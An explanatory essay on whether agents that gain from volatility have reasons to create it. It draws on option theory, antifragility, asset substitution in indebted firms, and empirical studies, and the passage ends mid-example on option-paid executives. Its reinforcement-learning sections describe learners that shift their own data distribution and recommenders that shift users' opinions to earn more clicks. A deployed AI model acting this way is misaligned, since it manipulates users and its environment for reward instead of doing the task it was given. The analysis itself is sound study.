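# Do agents rewarded for gaining from disorder learn to create disorder?

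## What it means to gain from disorder, and why that might lead an agent to cause it

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company or a program. It gains from disorder when its average payoff rises as its surroundings become more variable. The standard example is the holder of a stock option, who does better if the share price swings more widely, even if the share is worth no more on average. The owners of a heavily indebted firm can be in a similar position, and so can a learning program whose designers reward it for encountering things it failed to predict.

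An agent that gains from disorder may also have a reason to make its surroundings more volatile, and central bankers now ask whether trading algorithms do. Causing volatility is different from profiting from it or taking more risk. A speculator who owns options profits from a volatile market that other people have made. A gambler who doubles her stake takes more risk without changing how the roulette wheel spins. Of these examples, only someone who loosens the wheel's bearings would be causing disorder in the world. Evidence about speculators or gamblers therefore does not settle whether an agent will tamper with its surroundings.

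### Convex payoffs

If a payoff is the square of some quantity x, it is 100 when x holds steady at 10. If x is instead 5 or 15 with equal chance, x still averages 10, but the payoff is 25 or 225, which averages 125. The average payoff rises because the upward swing adds 125 and the downward swing takes away only 75.

A payoff that curves upward in this way is convex. The example is an instance of Jensen's inequality: for a convex function f, the average of f(x) is never less than f of the average x. For a concave payoff, which curves downward, the inequality reverses, and variation lowers the average. If the payoff is a straight line, variation doesn't change the average.

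How much an agent gains from disorder depends on the curvature of its payoff and the spread of outcomes. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022) compares an even chance of x + λ and x − λ with a steady x. For small λ, the average gain is about half the payoff's second derivative times λ². The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so for that payoff the gain is exactly λ², which is 25 when λ is 5 and quadruples when λ doubles.

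"More variable" also needs a definition. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared higher variance with three other ways of defining Y as riskier than X. Y might have the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever X is. Every risk-averse person might prefer X to Y. Or Y might result from a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability out of the middle of X's distribution into both tails without changing the mean. They proved that these three definitions are equivalent (allowing for repeated spreads) and that ranking by variance is not equivalent to them, so variance is the wrong definition here. Risk aversion in their sense means a concave utility function, and a convex function is a concave one turned upside down, so their theorem also implies that a mean-preserving spread never lowers the average of a convex payoff.

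### Options

Options are a clear example of convex payoffs. In the terms of Black and Scholes (1973), a call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise or striking price, and the right lapses on the expiration date. An American option can be exercised on any day until then, a European option only on one specified date. A put option is the corresponding right to sell. If the share price is x at expiration and the exercise price is p, the call pays the larger of x − p and zero, and the put pays the larger of p − x and zero.

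If a share stays at 10, a call option and a put option with a strike price of 10 both pay nothing. If the share is equally likely to end at 5 or 15, each option pays 2.5 on average. The payoff curves upward because the holder doesn't have to exercise the option when doing so would lose money.

Robert Merton turned this into a theorem, which *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* (Rasmusen, 2007) restates and proves. A mean-preserving spread in the asset's price never lowers the value of a call or a put, but it does not always raise it, contrary to what textbooks often say. Rasmusen gives the example of a share at $40 and a call with a strike price of $50. If prices of $10 to $15 and of $45 to $49 become more likely, and prices near $40 less likely, the share is riskier, but the call's value stays the same because the probabilities of prices above $50 have not changed.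 An option holder therefore gains from added risk only if it changes the probabilities of prices at which the option pays off.

Variance is an even worse guide to an option's value. In another of Rasmusen's examples, an asset worth 7 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2 is replaced by one worth 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. The mean stays at 8 and the variance rises from 4 to 16, but a call with a strike of 11, which paid 0.2 on average before, now never pays. Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, adds that even Merton's weaker statement can fail when investors value a dollar differently in different circumstances. An option may be worth less if it pays mostly when everyone is already rich.

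### Antifragility

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, chose the word "antifragile" as the opposite of fragile, to describe things that benefit from shocks and variability. The idea came directly from option trading, where traders call an option's sensitivity to volatility its vega. Taleb and Douady (2012) define fragility and antifragility as kinds of vega in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*.

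Fragility concerns outcomes below a threshold K, set well below the centre of the distribution, such as the point at which the coffee cup breaks. An object is fragile to the extent that its expected shortfall below K grows when the downward spread grows. Antifragility requires two conditions, so it is not simply the reverse of fragility. On the loss side, the payoff's sensitivity to spread must stay under a fixed bound. Over a stated range of good outcomes, the payoff must respond to upward spread at least as strongly as the underlying variable does, after the two are rescaled to comparable units. A call option qualifies, since its holder can lose no more than the price paid for it.

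Taleb and Douady call a convex payoff antifragile and a concave one fragile. An S-shaped payoff, convex among losses and concave among gains, is robust. The reverse shape, concave among losses and convex among gains, is fragile however large the gains are. Their example of a concave payoff is a government that expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion above the forecast only because the forecast ignored variation.

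Two restrictions on the concept of antifragility matter for any argument about motives. Taleb and West stress that a thing is antifragile only with respect to a single variable and over a limited range of variation, so a claim of antifragility must specify both. The definition also covers only how the thing responds to variation from outside, not what it does. Most proposals for antifragile AI treat antifragility the same way, including Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, and de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*.

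### From gaining to causing

To get from "this agent gains from disorder" to "this agent will create disorder" takes five premises:

1. The agent's payoff rises with disorder.
2. The agent's own actions can change how much disorder there is.
3. Changing it costs the agent less than the extra disorder brings in.
4. If the agent has to learn what pays, it discovers that this does.
5. Nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain.

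The definitions of convexity and antifragility establish only the first premise, exposure, which means that the agent gains from disorder. Exposure alone gives the agent no reason to act. Walter Oi gave a good example in 1961, a small firm in a competitive market that must accept the market price. Economist Writing Every Day's *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* (2026) explains that the firm produces more when the price is high and less when it is low, so its profit is convex in price. Suppose that making q units costs q²/2. The best output at price p is then p units, and the profit is p²/2. A steady price of 10 earns 50, while prices of 5 and 15 in equal measure earn 62.5 on average. The firm earns more when the price is volatile, but it has no way to make the price volatile.

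This holds for any agent whose actions cannot affect volatility, not just a small firm. Whatever volatility contributes to the agent's payoff is the same under every action, so it never changes which action is best. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents this with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable, which requires a path from the decision to the variable and another from the variable to the utility. The paper's example is a program that picks posts for a user in order to collect clicks. The posts may shift the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may have a reason to shift opinions. Removing the arrow from posts to opinions removes that reason, even though clicks still depend on opinions.

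Exposure can still change behavior in other ways. Oi's firm might open a branch in a more volatile market, but that market was just as volatile before the firm arrived.

An agent that gains from variability can have a reason to cause it when it can influence how much there is. In Taleb and West's main application, cancer treatment, the doctor sets the variability directly. She can replace two equal doses with one of 120% and one of 80%, which works better wherever the response is convex. If the effect were the square of the dose, two doses of 10 would score 200, doses of 12 and 8 would score 208, and doses of 14 and 6 would score 232. All five premises can hold here, though nobody would call the treatment sabotage. The doctor gives up nothing by varying the doses, and she keeps their average constant.

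### What it costs to make disorder

Outside the clinic, the average seldom stays fixed, and economists debated this problem decades ago. In *Does the Consumer Benefit from Price Instability?* (1944), Waugh argued that consumers gain from unstable prices because they can buy more when prices are low. Together with Oi's result for producers, this seemed to imply that destabilizing prices would make everyone better off. Paul Samuelson disagreed in *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability* (1972). He held that where competition has produced stability, "manufactured price instability" cannot make both producers and consumers better off, because a competitive equilibrium already leaves no way to benefit one party without hurting another.

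This works as a reply to Waugh and Oi taken together, under the usual assumptions about markets. But it does not rule out a single agent profiting from instability at other people's expense, which is the case that matters for whether an agent has a motive to cause it. Newbery and Stiglitz (1982), in *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices*, draw a more useful objection from the same debate. Destabilising prices changes how much people buy and produce, so widening the spread of prices generally changes the average price too.

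With the squared payoff, a spread of 5 either way around 10 raised the average payoff from 100 to 125. If creating the spread also lowers the mean to 9, the outcomes are 4 and 14 and the average payoff is 106, still more than the original 100. If the mean falls to 8, the average payoff is 89, and the agent would have done better to leave things alone. A mean-preserving spread isolates the effect of variability, but an agent meddling with a real market can't do that, so its payoff also depends on whatever else its meddling changes.

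Destabilising can still pay. Newbery and Stiglitz show that when prices already vary for outside reasons, such as the weather, and people cannot fully insure, further destabilisation can benefit both producers and consumers. Influence and exposure can also occur together. Friberg and Martensen, in *Variability and average profits*, found that Oi's kind of gain extends to a firm with a downward-sloping demand curve, meaning one with some power over its own price.

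### What changes when the agent has to learn

A trader can work out on paper that volatility is profitable, but a learning program has to discover by trial and error that it increases its reward. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to get more of it. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. The reward may come from the task, like points in a game, or may be intrinsic, meaning that the program computes it from its own learning or predictions. For example, an intrinsic reward may be larger when events differ more from the program's predictions.

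Rewards also arrive over time, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward one step later is worth relative to the same reward now. Creating disorder often reduces reward at first and increases it later. Suppose a disruptive action reduces reward by 1 now and adds 1.5 at the next step. The later gain is worth 1.35 with a discount factor of 0.9, which outweighs the initial loss, but only 0.75 with a discount factor of 0.5, which does not. A learner with a discount factor of 0 is myopic and gives no weight to any reward that disorder brings later.

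*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms that fit the five premises well. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour, as when a news recommender drives off the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner does perform it. An incentive to create disorder is therefore present when the agent has exposure and influence and would gain more from the disorder than it would lose by creating it. Discovery requires a training method that reveals the incentive, and enough training. Even then, the agent may not pursue the incentive if it has a stronger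 one to do something else.

An agent has a reason to cause disorder, in the sense used here, if doing so would increase its reward. It may or may not learn to act on that reason, and some agents that have it may never cause disorder.

### A model of chosen volatility

A small model puts most of this in one line. Let s be the level of volatility, and s₀ its natural level, the one that would prevail if the agent did nothing. The agent chooses s to maximise

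a·s² − k(s − s₀)²

Here a is the agent's exposure, and k is how strongly the surroundings resist a push in either direction. The a·s² term comes from the earlier example, where the payoff was x². If x has mean m and standard deviation s, then x² averages m² + s², and dropping the constant m² leaves a·s² with a = 1.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a·s = k(s − s₀), and so a best choice of

s = k·s₀ / (k − a), provided that k is greater than a.

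Compared with doing nothing, the agent comes out ahead by a²·s₀²/(k − a). With s₀ = 1 and k = 4:

| Exposure a | Best volatility | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 3.9 | 40 | 152.1 |

An agent with a convex payoff pushes volatility above its natural level, while an agent with a concave payoff, like the government with its deficit, pushes it below. Krueger and colleagues built a test around the motive to reduce volatility. A predictor guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. If it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round, but removes the other number's whole variance from the expected loss in the next. An agent that can influence volatility therefore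 has a reason to increase it only if its payoff is convex.

Some of the premises can fail within the model. As k grows without limit, the best choice returns to s₀, and the agent is in the position of Oi's firm. If the agent also values something that disorder damages at a rate of c·s², then a − c replaces a. With a = 1 and c = 2, an agent that profits from volatility still lowers it to 0.8. The discovery premise cannot fail here, because the agent is given the formula.

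In the model, any positive exposure, however slight, produces some extra disorder. This result is suspect because it depends on very small pushes having almost no cost. Real meddling tends to have a fixed cost, such as the effort of finding out how to do it or the risk of prosecution. With a fixed cost of 0.4, the agent with a = 1 doesn't meddle, because meddling would otherwise gain it only 0.33.

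When a reaches k, there is no finite best choice. Every increase in volatility gains the agent more than it loses, so the agent wants as much as it can get. No real payoff behaves like that for long. A call option never pays more than the share is worth, so its average payoff cannot exceed the average share price, however volatile the market. Because antifragility is local, a·s² describes a payoff fairly well only near the agent's current position. Still, when exposure is strong and resistance is weak, something other than the payoff has to limit disorder.

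### Four payoffs that resemble one another

People say that an agent "profits from chaos" in at least four different situations, and the agent's reasons differ in each.

The case described so far is a payoff that is convex in some outside variable. For example, someone who holds a call and a put with the same strike gains when the share price moves a long way in either direction.

An insurance policy that pays 100 if a warehouse burns down is worth 100 times the probability of fire, so its value is linear in that probability. The outcome is most uncertain when the probability is one half, but the policyholder does best when fire is certain, and so has a motive for arson but not for volatility. A put option held alone gives its holder a motive to raise volatility and a motive to lower the share price, because the option gains value in either case. If a put holder talks the share price down,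 that is therefore weak evidence that convexity leads to disorder.

A mechanic who earns 50 per repair makes 500 from ten breakdowns, whether they are spread evenly over the year or all happen in one week, so variability again makes no difference. The mechanic earns only from machines that break and can be repaired, so a machine damaged beyond repair brings in no more than one that never breaks.

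A reward for unpredictability differs from a reward for variability. Suppose a program earns the square of its own prediction error. If it predicts a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, it earns 0.25 on every flip, because its best guess is always 0.5. Suppose instead that it predicts a quantity that alternates daily between 5 and 15. An agent that earns the square of that quantity keeps averaging 125, compared with 100 if the quantity stayed at 10, but the program earns nothing once it has learned the pattern. Taleb and West group uncertainty, variability, randomness, error and entropy in a "disorder cluster", and hold that whatever gains from one of them gains from all of them. The alternating quantity is a counterexample, since it is variable without being uncertain, and an agent rewarded for surprise would have no reason to produce it.

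## Shareholders of an indebted firm

A firm that borrows promises its lenders a fixed sum, and its shareholders keep whatever is left. If the assets are worth less than that sum, the shareholders lose their shares but owe nothing more, because their liability is limited. Their payoff is therefore convex in the value of the firm's assets, so they gain from a wider spread of outcomes. They can also change the spread, because they choose what the firm invests in, directly or through managers. The suspicion that they will widen the spread dates back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that freedom from losses beyond a limited sum "encourages many people to become adventurers in joint stock companies" (quoted in Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025, *Outside options and risk attitude*).

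### Equity as a call option

Black and Scholes described the connection with options in the paper that gave their pricing formula. They imagined a company whose only asset is a holding of shares in another company. It has sold bonds that pay no interest and fall due in ten years. It will then sell the holding, repay the bondholders if it can, and give any remaining money to its own shareholders. If the holding sells for V and the company owes the bondholders D, the shareholders receive the larger of V − D and zero, which is also what a call option on the holding with a strike price of D would pay. In effect the bondholders own the assets, and the shareholders have an option to buy them back by repaying the debt.

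Bonds that pay interest complicate this. Each interest payment gives shareholders the right to make the next one, so the shares are an option on an option, and so on until the final repayment. The Black–Scholes formula can't price these nested options because it assumes that the underlying asset has constant volatility. Here the underlying asset is itself an option, and its volatility changes with the price of its own underlying asset and the time left.

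Robert Merton applied the same reasoning to lenders in *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973). In Mitchell's interview *Model Mind* (2004), Merton describes a risky loan as a safe loan minus a guarantee. Anyone who lends to a firm that might fail is also insuring the firm's assets against falling below the debt. That insurance is a put option held by the shareholders, and it becomes more valuable when the assets become more volatile. If volatility rises but the total value of the assets stays the same, the shareholders gain exactly what the lenders lose.

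### Asset substitution

Suppose a firm owes 100 and must choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project pays 110. The risky project pays 170 or 30 with equal probability.

| | Safe project | Risky project | Risky project, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 110 | 170 or 30 | 100 |
| Shareholders | 10 | 70 or 0 | 35 |
| Creditors | 100 | 100 or 30 | 65 |

The risky project is worth 10 less in total but 25 more to the shareholders, because it costs the creditors 35. When a firm switches to such a project after borrowing, economists call it asset substitution. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared the shareholders' position to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate and a very small stake of one's own. Their general rule is that the change in the value of the shares equals the amount taken from creditors minus the fall in the value of the firm, which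 here is 35 − 10 = 25. Shareholders will therefore accept a worse project whenever it takes more from creditors than it reduces the firm's value.

Jensen and Meckling began with a case in which no total value is lost. Their two projects have the same expected payoff and move equally with the market, so they have the same market value and differ only in variance. An owner promises to take the low-variance project, sells bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then takes the high-variance one. Because the shares are a call option, the higher variance raises their value, and the bonds fall by the same amount.

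Galai and Masulis (1976), in *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, combined option pricing with the capital asset pricing model, the standard account of how investors price risk, and showed how unexpected changes in a firm's assets affect its debt and equity differently. Cao, Simin and Zhao, in *Can Growth Options Explain the Trend in Idiosyncratic Risk?*, explain that shareholders in this model gain when the firm becomes more volatile, because their shares become more valuable and carry less market risk, the risk that investors can't diversify away. Both results hold fixed the firm's value, its ratio of debt to equity and the market risk of its assets, so the extra variance must be specific to the firm.

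The shareholders' choice also depends on how much the firm owes. If the debt is D, somewhere between 30 and 110, the safe project leaves them 110 − D and the risky one leaves them (170 − D)/2 on average. The two are equal when D is 50. When D is lower, the shareholders bear enough of the possible loss to choose the safe project, even though they still have limited liability. MacMinn proved a version of this result. *Optimal Investment and Premium Policies under Risk Shifting and Solvency Regulation* (Filipović, Kremslehner and Muermann, 2011) summarises it as showing that only a firm with enough debt switches from the less risky project to the riskier one.

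The creditors in the table lose 35 only if they don't foresee the switch. Creditors who foresee it will pay just 65 for a promise of 100. An owner who sells them the bonds then has 65 in cash and shares worth 35, or 100 in all. If she could have committed herself to the safe project, she would have had 110. She therefore bears the loss of 10 rather than the creditors, and before borrowing she has a motive to make the gamble impossible. She would have 106 if she could guarantee the safe project at a cost of 4, or 109 if a clause in the loan contract let creditors police her choice at a cost of 1. Jensen and Meckling show that she will prefer whichever method is cheaper, because creditors deduct the cost of policing from the price they pay for the bonds.

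Fama and Miller published a similar numerical example in 1972 but called such situations "probably unimportant", because an investment worth more than it costs generally raises the share price and also makes the debt safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question, since shareholders can also gain from investments worth less than they cost.

### What volatility is worth to shareholders

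The Black–Scholes formula puts a price on the temptation. Suppose that the firm's assets are worth 100 today, that debt of 100 falls due in a year, and that the interest rate is zero. The shares are then worth

100 × (2N(σ/2) − 1)

where σ is the yearly volatility of the assets and N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At a volatility of 20% the shares are worth about 8.0, and at 40% about 15.9. The assets are worth 100 in both cases, so the debt falls from 92.0 to 84.1. Doubling the volatility has moved 7.9 from the creditors to the shareholders.

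The same formula in its general form gives the gain at other levels of debt, with assets still worth 100:

| Debt | Shares at 20% volatility | Shares at 40% volatility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

With debt of 50, the creditors are almost certain to be repaid at either volatility, so shareholders can gain very little at their expense. With debt of 150, shareholders gain less than with debt of 100, but they have almost nothing to lose, and the gain multiplies the value of their shares about twentyfold.

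The figures depend on the formula's assumptions. Jensen and Meckling point out that the formula takes the value of the firm as given, whereas in the two-project example the debt itself leads shareholders to choose a project that lowers that value. Option pricing is therefore not strictly correct here. Greater risk also does not always benefit shareholders. If a firm has assets of 60 and debt of 100, its shareholders gain nothing from a gamble that leaves the assets at 30 or 90, because neither outcome covers the debt. Jagannathan's objection applies to shares too. If the risky project succeeds only in a boom, its 70 may be worth less to the shareholders than the same sum in a slump.

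Where the incentive does hold, it may lead shareholders to risk everything the firm has. Filipović and colleagues model an insurance company whose shareholders decide how much of its capital to put into a risky asset. The policyholders are in effect creditors. If the shareholders can't commit to an amount before selling the policies, they invest all the capital. Their expected payoff is convex in the amount invested, so investing part of the capital is never better than both investing none and investing all of it. This corresponds to the case in the earlier model of chosen volatility where exposure is so strong that no finite level of volatility is best. The insurer is limited only by its capital or by a solvency rule.

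A creditor's attitude to risk depends on her place in the queue for repayment. Suppose a firm owes 60 to senior creditors, who are repaid first, and 10 to junior ones. The junior creditors receive nothing if the assets end below 60, everything above 60 if they end between 60 and 70, and 10 if they end higher. Their claim is a call option with a strike price of 60, minus one with a strike price of 70, so its payoff curves upward at 60 and downward at 70. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Risk-Taking Motivation of Subordinated Debtholders* (Heller, Peleg Lazar and Raviv, 2019) shows that when the firm is worth little, more risk raises the value of such a claim only up to a point. Black and Cox had claimed in 1976 that the value simply rises with risk in that case.

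With assets of 62, one year to run and an interest rate of 1%, the junior debt is most valuable when the volatility is

√(ln(60 × 70 / 62²) − 0.02) ≈ 26.2%

Beyond that, a bigger gamble mostly adds to the chance of ending far below 60, and the junior creditors gain nothing from a bigger win. If the assets are worth more than about 64.2, the junior creditors want as little risk as possible. On this analysis, junior creditors would restrain a healthy bank but push a failing one towards more risk, though not to the extremes its shareholders might want. This only partly supports regulators' hope that junior creditors would restrain risky banks.

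### Evidence from firms

This theory is hard to test because outsiders seldom know how risky a firm's projects are, and firms don't fall into financial trouble at random. Managers who like risk may take on both heavy debt and risky projects, even if the debt didn't cause the risk-taking. Chen and Duchin call the evidence mixed and cite several studies on each side.

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, found signs of risk-shifting in 40 years of data. A healthy firm has a reason to postpone investment when the outlook is uncertain, because waiting may show whether the project is worth doing. Its investment should therefore fall as volatility rises. Shareholders of a distressed firm may prefer to invest at once because they can gain from the uncertainty. Eisdorfer found that volatility did raise investment by distressed firms, and that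 their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. If these firms had simply found good opportunities in turbulent times, the value would not have fallen. Eisdorfer tested how much firms invest when conditions are already volatile, but not whether they choose the riskier of two projects.

Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019), in *In the Path of the Storm*, came closer to observing that choice. They studied American industrial firms hit by hurricanes, which can push a firm towards distress regardless of its managers' attitude to risk. Moderately distressed firms responded by investing in riskier, lower-value lines of business, but highly distressed firms did not. In an earlier manuscript (2018), they add that the moderately distressed firms changed their mix by closing low-risk lines with high average Q, a measure of market value relative to the cost of the assets. These firms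 then failed at abnormally high rates. The failures alone would prove little, since a hurricane can ruin a firm that changes nothing, but closing safe and valuable businesses matches what the owners in the two-project example would do.

The main evidence on the other side comes from oil and gas. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, chose that industry because American firms must report separately what they spend on exploring for new fields and on developing known ones. Exploration is much riskier. In his sample, 26.4% of 12,574 exploratory wells were unsuccessful, against 4.3% of 88,277 development wells. He collected the spending figures for 184 firms by hand and measured the share of investment that went to exploration.

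That share fell as debt rose, the opposite of what we would expect if heavily indebted owners gamble. An increase of one standard deviation in leverage, the weight of debt in a firm's finances, went with an exploration share 8.5% below average, and in the quarter of the sample with the highest leverage the share was 21.6% lower. Firms also cut back on exploration in the years before they declared bankruptcy. Because firms choose their own debt, Gilje used the commodity shocks of 1998 and 2008, which raised leverage without the firms choosing it. The firms whose leverage rose cut their risk relative to a control group, which was needed because a fall in the oil price could discourage exploration at any firm, indebted or not.

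Gilje's measure also addresses another possible explanation, that debt led the firms to invest less overall. Jensen and Meckling credit Myers with showing that an indebted firm may refuse profitable investments when the proceeds would go mainly to its creditors. But Gilje measured the share of spending that went to risky projects, which wouldn't change if a firm cut exploration and development by the same proportion. He still can't rule out that the firms took more risk in some way that the drilling figures don't show.

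A failing firm could also gamble with its pension fund's investments and leave the losses to others. Chen and Duchin list Rauh's 2009 study of pension funds, along with Gilje's study, among the work that finds no move into riskier investments as firms become distressed.

Aretz and colleagues and Gilje disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found gambling by the most indebted firms, where the simple theory predicts it most strongly. They differ about firms in moderate trouble, and the hurricane study by Aretz and colleagues is good evidence that some owners of these firms do shift risk. Gilje's results make it unlikely that the average indebted firm does so, at least in an industry where lenders monitor borrowers closely.

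### Why firms hold back

Both studies attribute much of the restraint to lenders. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run the firm. Some covenants address ways shareholders can take money from creditors without making the firm riskier. In Black and Scholes's extreme case, a company sells all its assets and pays the proceeds to its shareholders as a dividend, leaving the bonds worthless. Bond contracts therefore limit dividends and may also forbid new debt that ranks equally with or ahead of the old.

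A covenant against risky projects is much harder to write. Jensen and Meckling thought that complete protection would require clauses on most aspects of the business, which would leave the bondholders practically managing the firm. None of the bank contracts Gilje studied restricted exploration. The banks relied on financial covenants, which let a lender intervene when a borrower breaches a financial target, even if the lender didn't foresee the particular risky project. Firms that had more and stricter covenants before the shock cut their risk most. Firms with bank loans and with debt due soon also cut risk more than others.

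Other research supports this account. Esmer describes research in which borrowers significantly change their investment, financing and dividend policies after breaching a covenant. Aretz and colleagues found that creditors used such breaches to stop highly distressed firms from raising their risk. This would explain why the gambling they found was among moderately distressed firms, which had enough debt to be tempted but had not yet given their lenders a reason to step in.

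Managers may also have more to lose than shareholders do. Suppose a manager owns a tenth of the shares in the two-project firm, so that the safe project gives her 1 and the risky one gives her 3.5 on average. If creditors would dismiss her after a default, and her job is worth more than 5 to her, a one-in-two chance of losing it outweighs the average gain of 2.5 on her shares. Jensen and Meckling mention in a footnote that managers with well-paid jobs, or with skills useful mainly to one firm, have a reason to avoid bankruptcy even where the shareholders would accept the risk. Paying managers in options encourages them to take more risk.

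A firm that expects to borrow again has a reason to keep its lenders' trust. Suppose the owner in the example borrows for a similar pair of projects every year. She gains 25 once by cheating lenders who trust her. If later lenders never trust her, they will pay only 65 for a promise of 100, and she loses 10 in each following year. Cheating then leaves her worse off if her yearly discount factor is above about 0.71. Reputation restrains a firm least when it is close to collapse and most tempted to cheat, because it may not borrow again.

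Customers and staff can also impose costs on a firm well before it defaults. Jensen and Meckling give the example of a computer manufacturer. Its buyers depend on it for maintenance and new software, so they may stay away if it looks likely to fail. Executives may also demand higher pay to work there. These losses may matter more than the legal bill. Warner's study of 11 railroad bankruptcies found that fees and similar payments averaged only 2.5% of the firm's value three years before bankruptcy.

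Costs of this kind can give shareholders a reason to reduce risk without any promise to creditors. In *Financial distress and corporate risk management*, Purnanandam (2008) built a model in which shareholders hedge, or buy protection against losses, even after the firm has borrowed. In this model, moderately indebted firms hedge more as their debts grow, while highly indebted ones hedge less. That is close to the opposite of what Aretz and colleagues observed. Part of the conflict may be only apparent, because Purnanandam models what shareholders would choose, while the hurricane study also reflects what creditors allowed. But the results for firms in moderate trouble do seem to conflict, unless "moderate" means different things in the two studies.

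Limited liability may still affect owners' attitudes to risk despite these restraints. Curello and colleagues treat it as an outside option, which lets someone facing an outcome worth v take a fallback worth k instead if k is larger. They prove that adding such an option always makes a person less averse to risk, but a cautious owner can become less cautious and still turn down a gamble. Gilje's drillers may therefore have had an incentive to shift risk and still cut their exploration, because other reasons for caution were stronger.

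### Convertible debt and shared profits

Creditors can ask for part of the winnings instead of forbidding the gamble. Convertible debt gives them the right to exchange what the firm owes them for shares. Suppose the creditors in the two-project example can swap their 100 of debt for 90% of the shares once they know how the project turned out. If the firm takes the safe project, those shares are worth 99, so the creditors keep the debt and the original shareholders get 10 as before. If it takes the risky project and succeeds, the creditors convert and receive 153, which leaves the original shareholders 17. If the risky project fails, the original shareholders get nothing. The gamble now gives them 8.5 on average instead of 35, so they prefer the safe project.

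The shareholders lose nothing by agreeing to this if they keep to the safe project. Green (1984) analysed the idea formally. In Filipović and colleagues' summary of his model, a firm can divide its money between a safer and a riskier project, each with diminishing returns. Ordinary debt leads the firm to put too much into the riskier project, and convertible bonds can remove this distortion. MacMinn reached the same conclusion for a firm that must choose between the two projects.

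However, convertible debt deters the gamble only if its terms fit the projects. If the creditors could convert into only 80% of the shares, the gamble would still give the original shareholders 17 on average, and they would take it. The creditors' share has to be above about 88% to deter them. The protection can also fail if the business deteriorates, because convertible debt takes away most of the shareholders' upside but doesn't make them pay for losses. If the safe project paid only 100, it would leave them nothing, and they would again prefer the gamble, which would give them 8.5 on average.

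Many life insurance policies similarly combine a guaranteed payment with a share of any surplus above a threshold. *Optimal Capital Structure for Life Insurance Companies Offering Surplus Participation* (Fießinger and Stadje, 2026) shows in a model that this sharing reduces the shareholders' gains when the assets do well, so that their payoff is no longer convex. The motive for asset substitution then almost vanishes for contracts of up to 50 years. Policies with some form of profit sharing account for about a quarter of premiums in the European life sector, and German law requires insurers to share surpluses. Elsewhere insurers choose whether to offer such policies, and restraining the shareholders is only one consideration. In the model, an insurer with a low tax rate may do better with a guarantee alone.

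### The firm's own risk

A firm that takes the risky project makes only its own results more variable. Black and Scholes imagined a company whose shareholders would gain if it sold its holding and bought a more volatile share, but the trade wouldn't make either share fluctuate more. An oil firm that drills an exploratory well doesn't make the price of oil more volatile. These owners are exposed to disorder in the wider world and can choose their bets, but they usually have very little influence over it.

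The theory of Galai and Masulis concerns variance peculiar to one firm, which can grow while the market stays calm, so it doesn't imply that shareholders would seek disorder in the wider world. Earlier research found that over four decades the share returns of individual firms became more volatile while those of industries and the whole market did not. Cao and colleagues attribute this trend to growth options, which are opportunities to make new investments, because managers with more projects to choose from can pick riskier ones. They find that measures of these opportunities explain more than 63% of the variation in firm-specific volatility.

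This is weak evidence of gambling at creditors' expense, though. In the data of Cao and colleagues, when a firm's value changed by 1%, the value of its shares changed by almost 1% on average. In the option-pricing example, with debt of 100 and volatility of 20%, the shares' value would change by 6.8%. The shares in the sample therefore behaved much more like plain ownership than like an option. Firms with many opportunities may also be volatile whether or not they have debt.

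Risk-taking by individual firms can still harm others. Curello and colleagues note that several financial crises arose partly because bankers placed risky bets knowing they would not be personally liable for large losses. If many banks place similar bets, they can fail together. But those bankers gained from the chance of a large win, which would have been worth just as much to them if the financial system had stayed calm. They would have had a motive to cause a crisis only if they stood to gain from market turmoil and could influence it.

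## Managers and fund managers paid with options

Managers often have more to lose from a failed gamble than shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies. Boards have tried to make managers bolder by paying them in options. By the end of the 1990s, options made up about half of the pay of S&P 500 chief executives (Shue and Townsend, 2017, *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*). Hedge fund managers' pay is also convex, because they usually receive a share of the gains but don't pay back a share of the losses.

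A manager who cared only about her average pay would want more risk under either contract. But most managers are probably risk-averse: an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. Their wealth is a convex function of the firm's value, but their utility is a concave function of their wealth, so their utility can be either convex or concave in the firm's value.

### How more options can mean less risk

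Suppose a firm's share price is 100 and its chief executive holds options with a strike price of 90. She can leave the price where it is, or start a project that will move it to 75 or 125 with equal probability. Each option pays 10 if she does nothing. If she starts the project, each option pays either 35 or 0, an average of 17.5.

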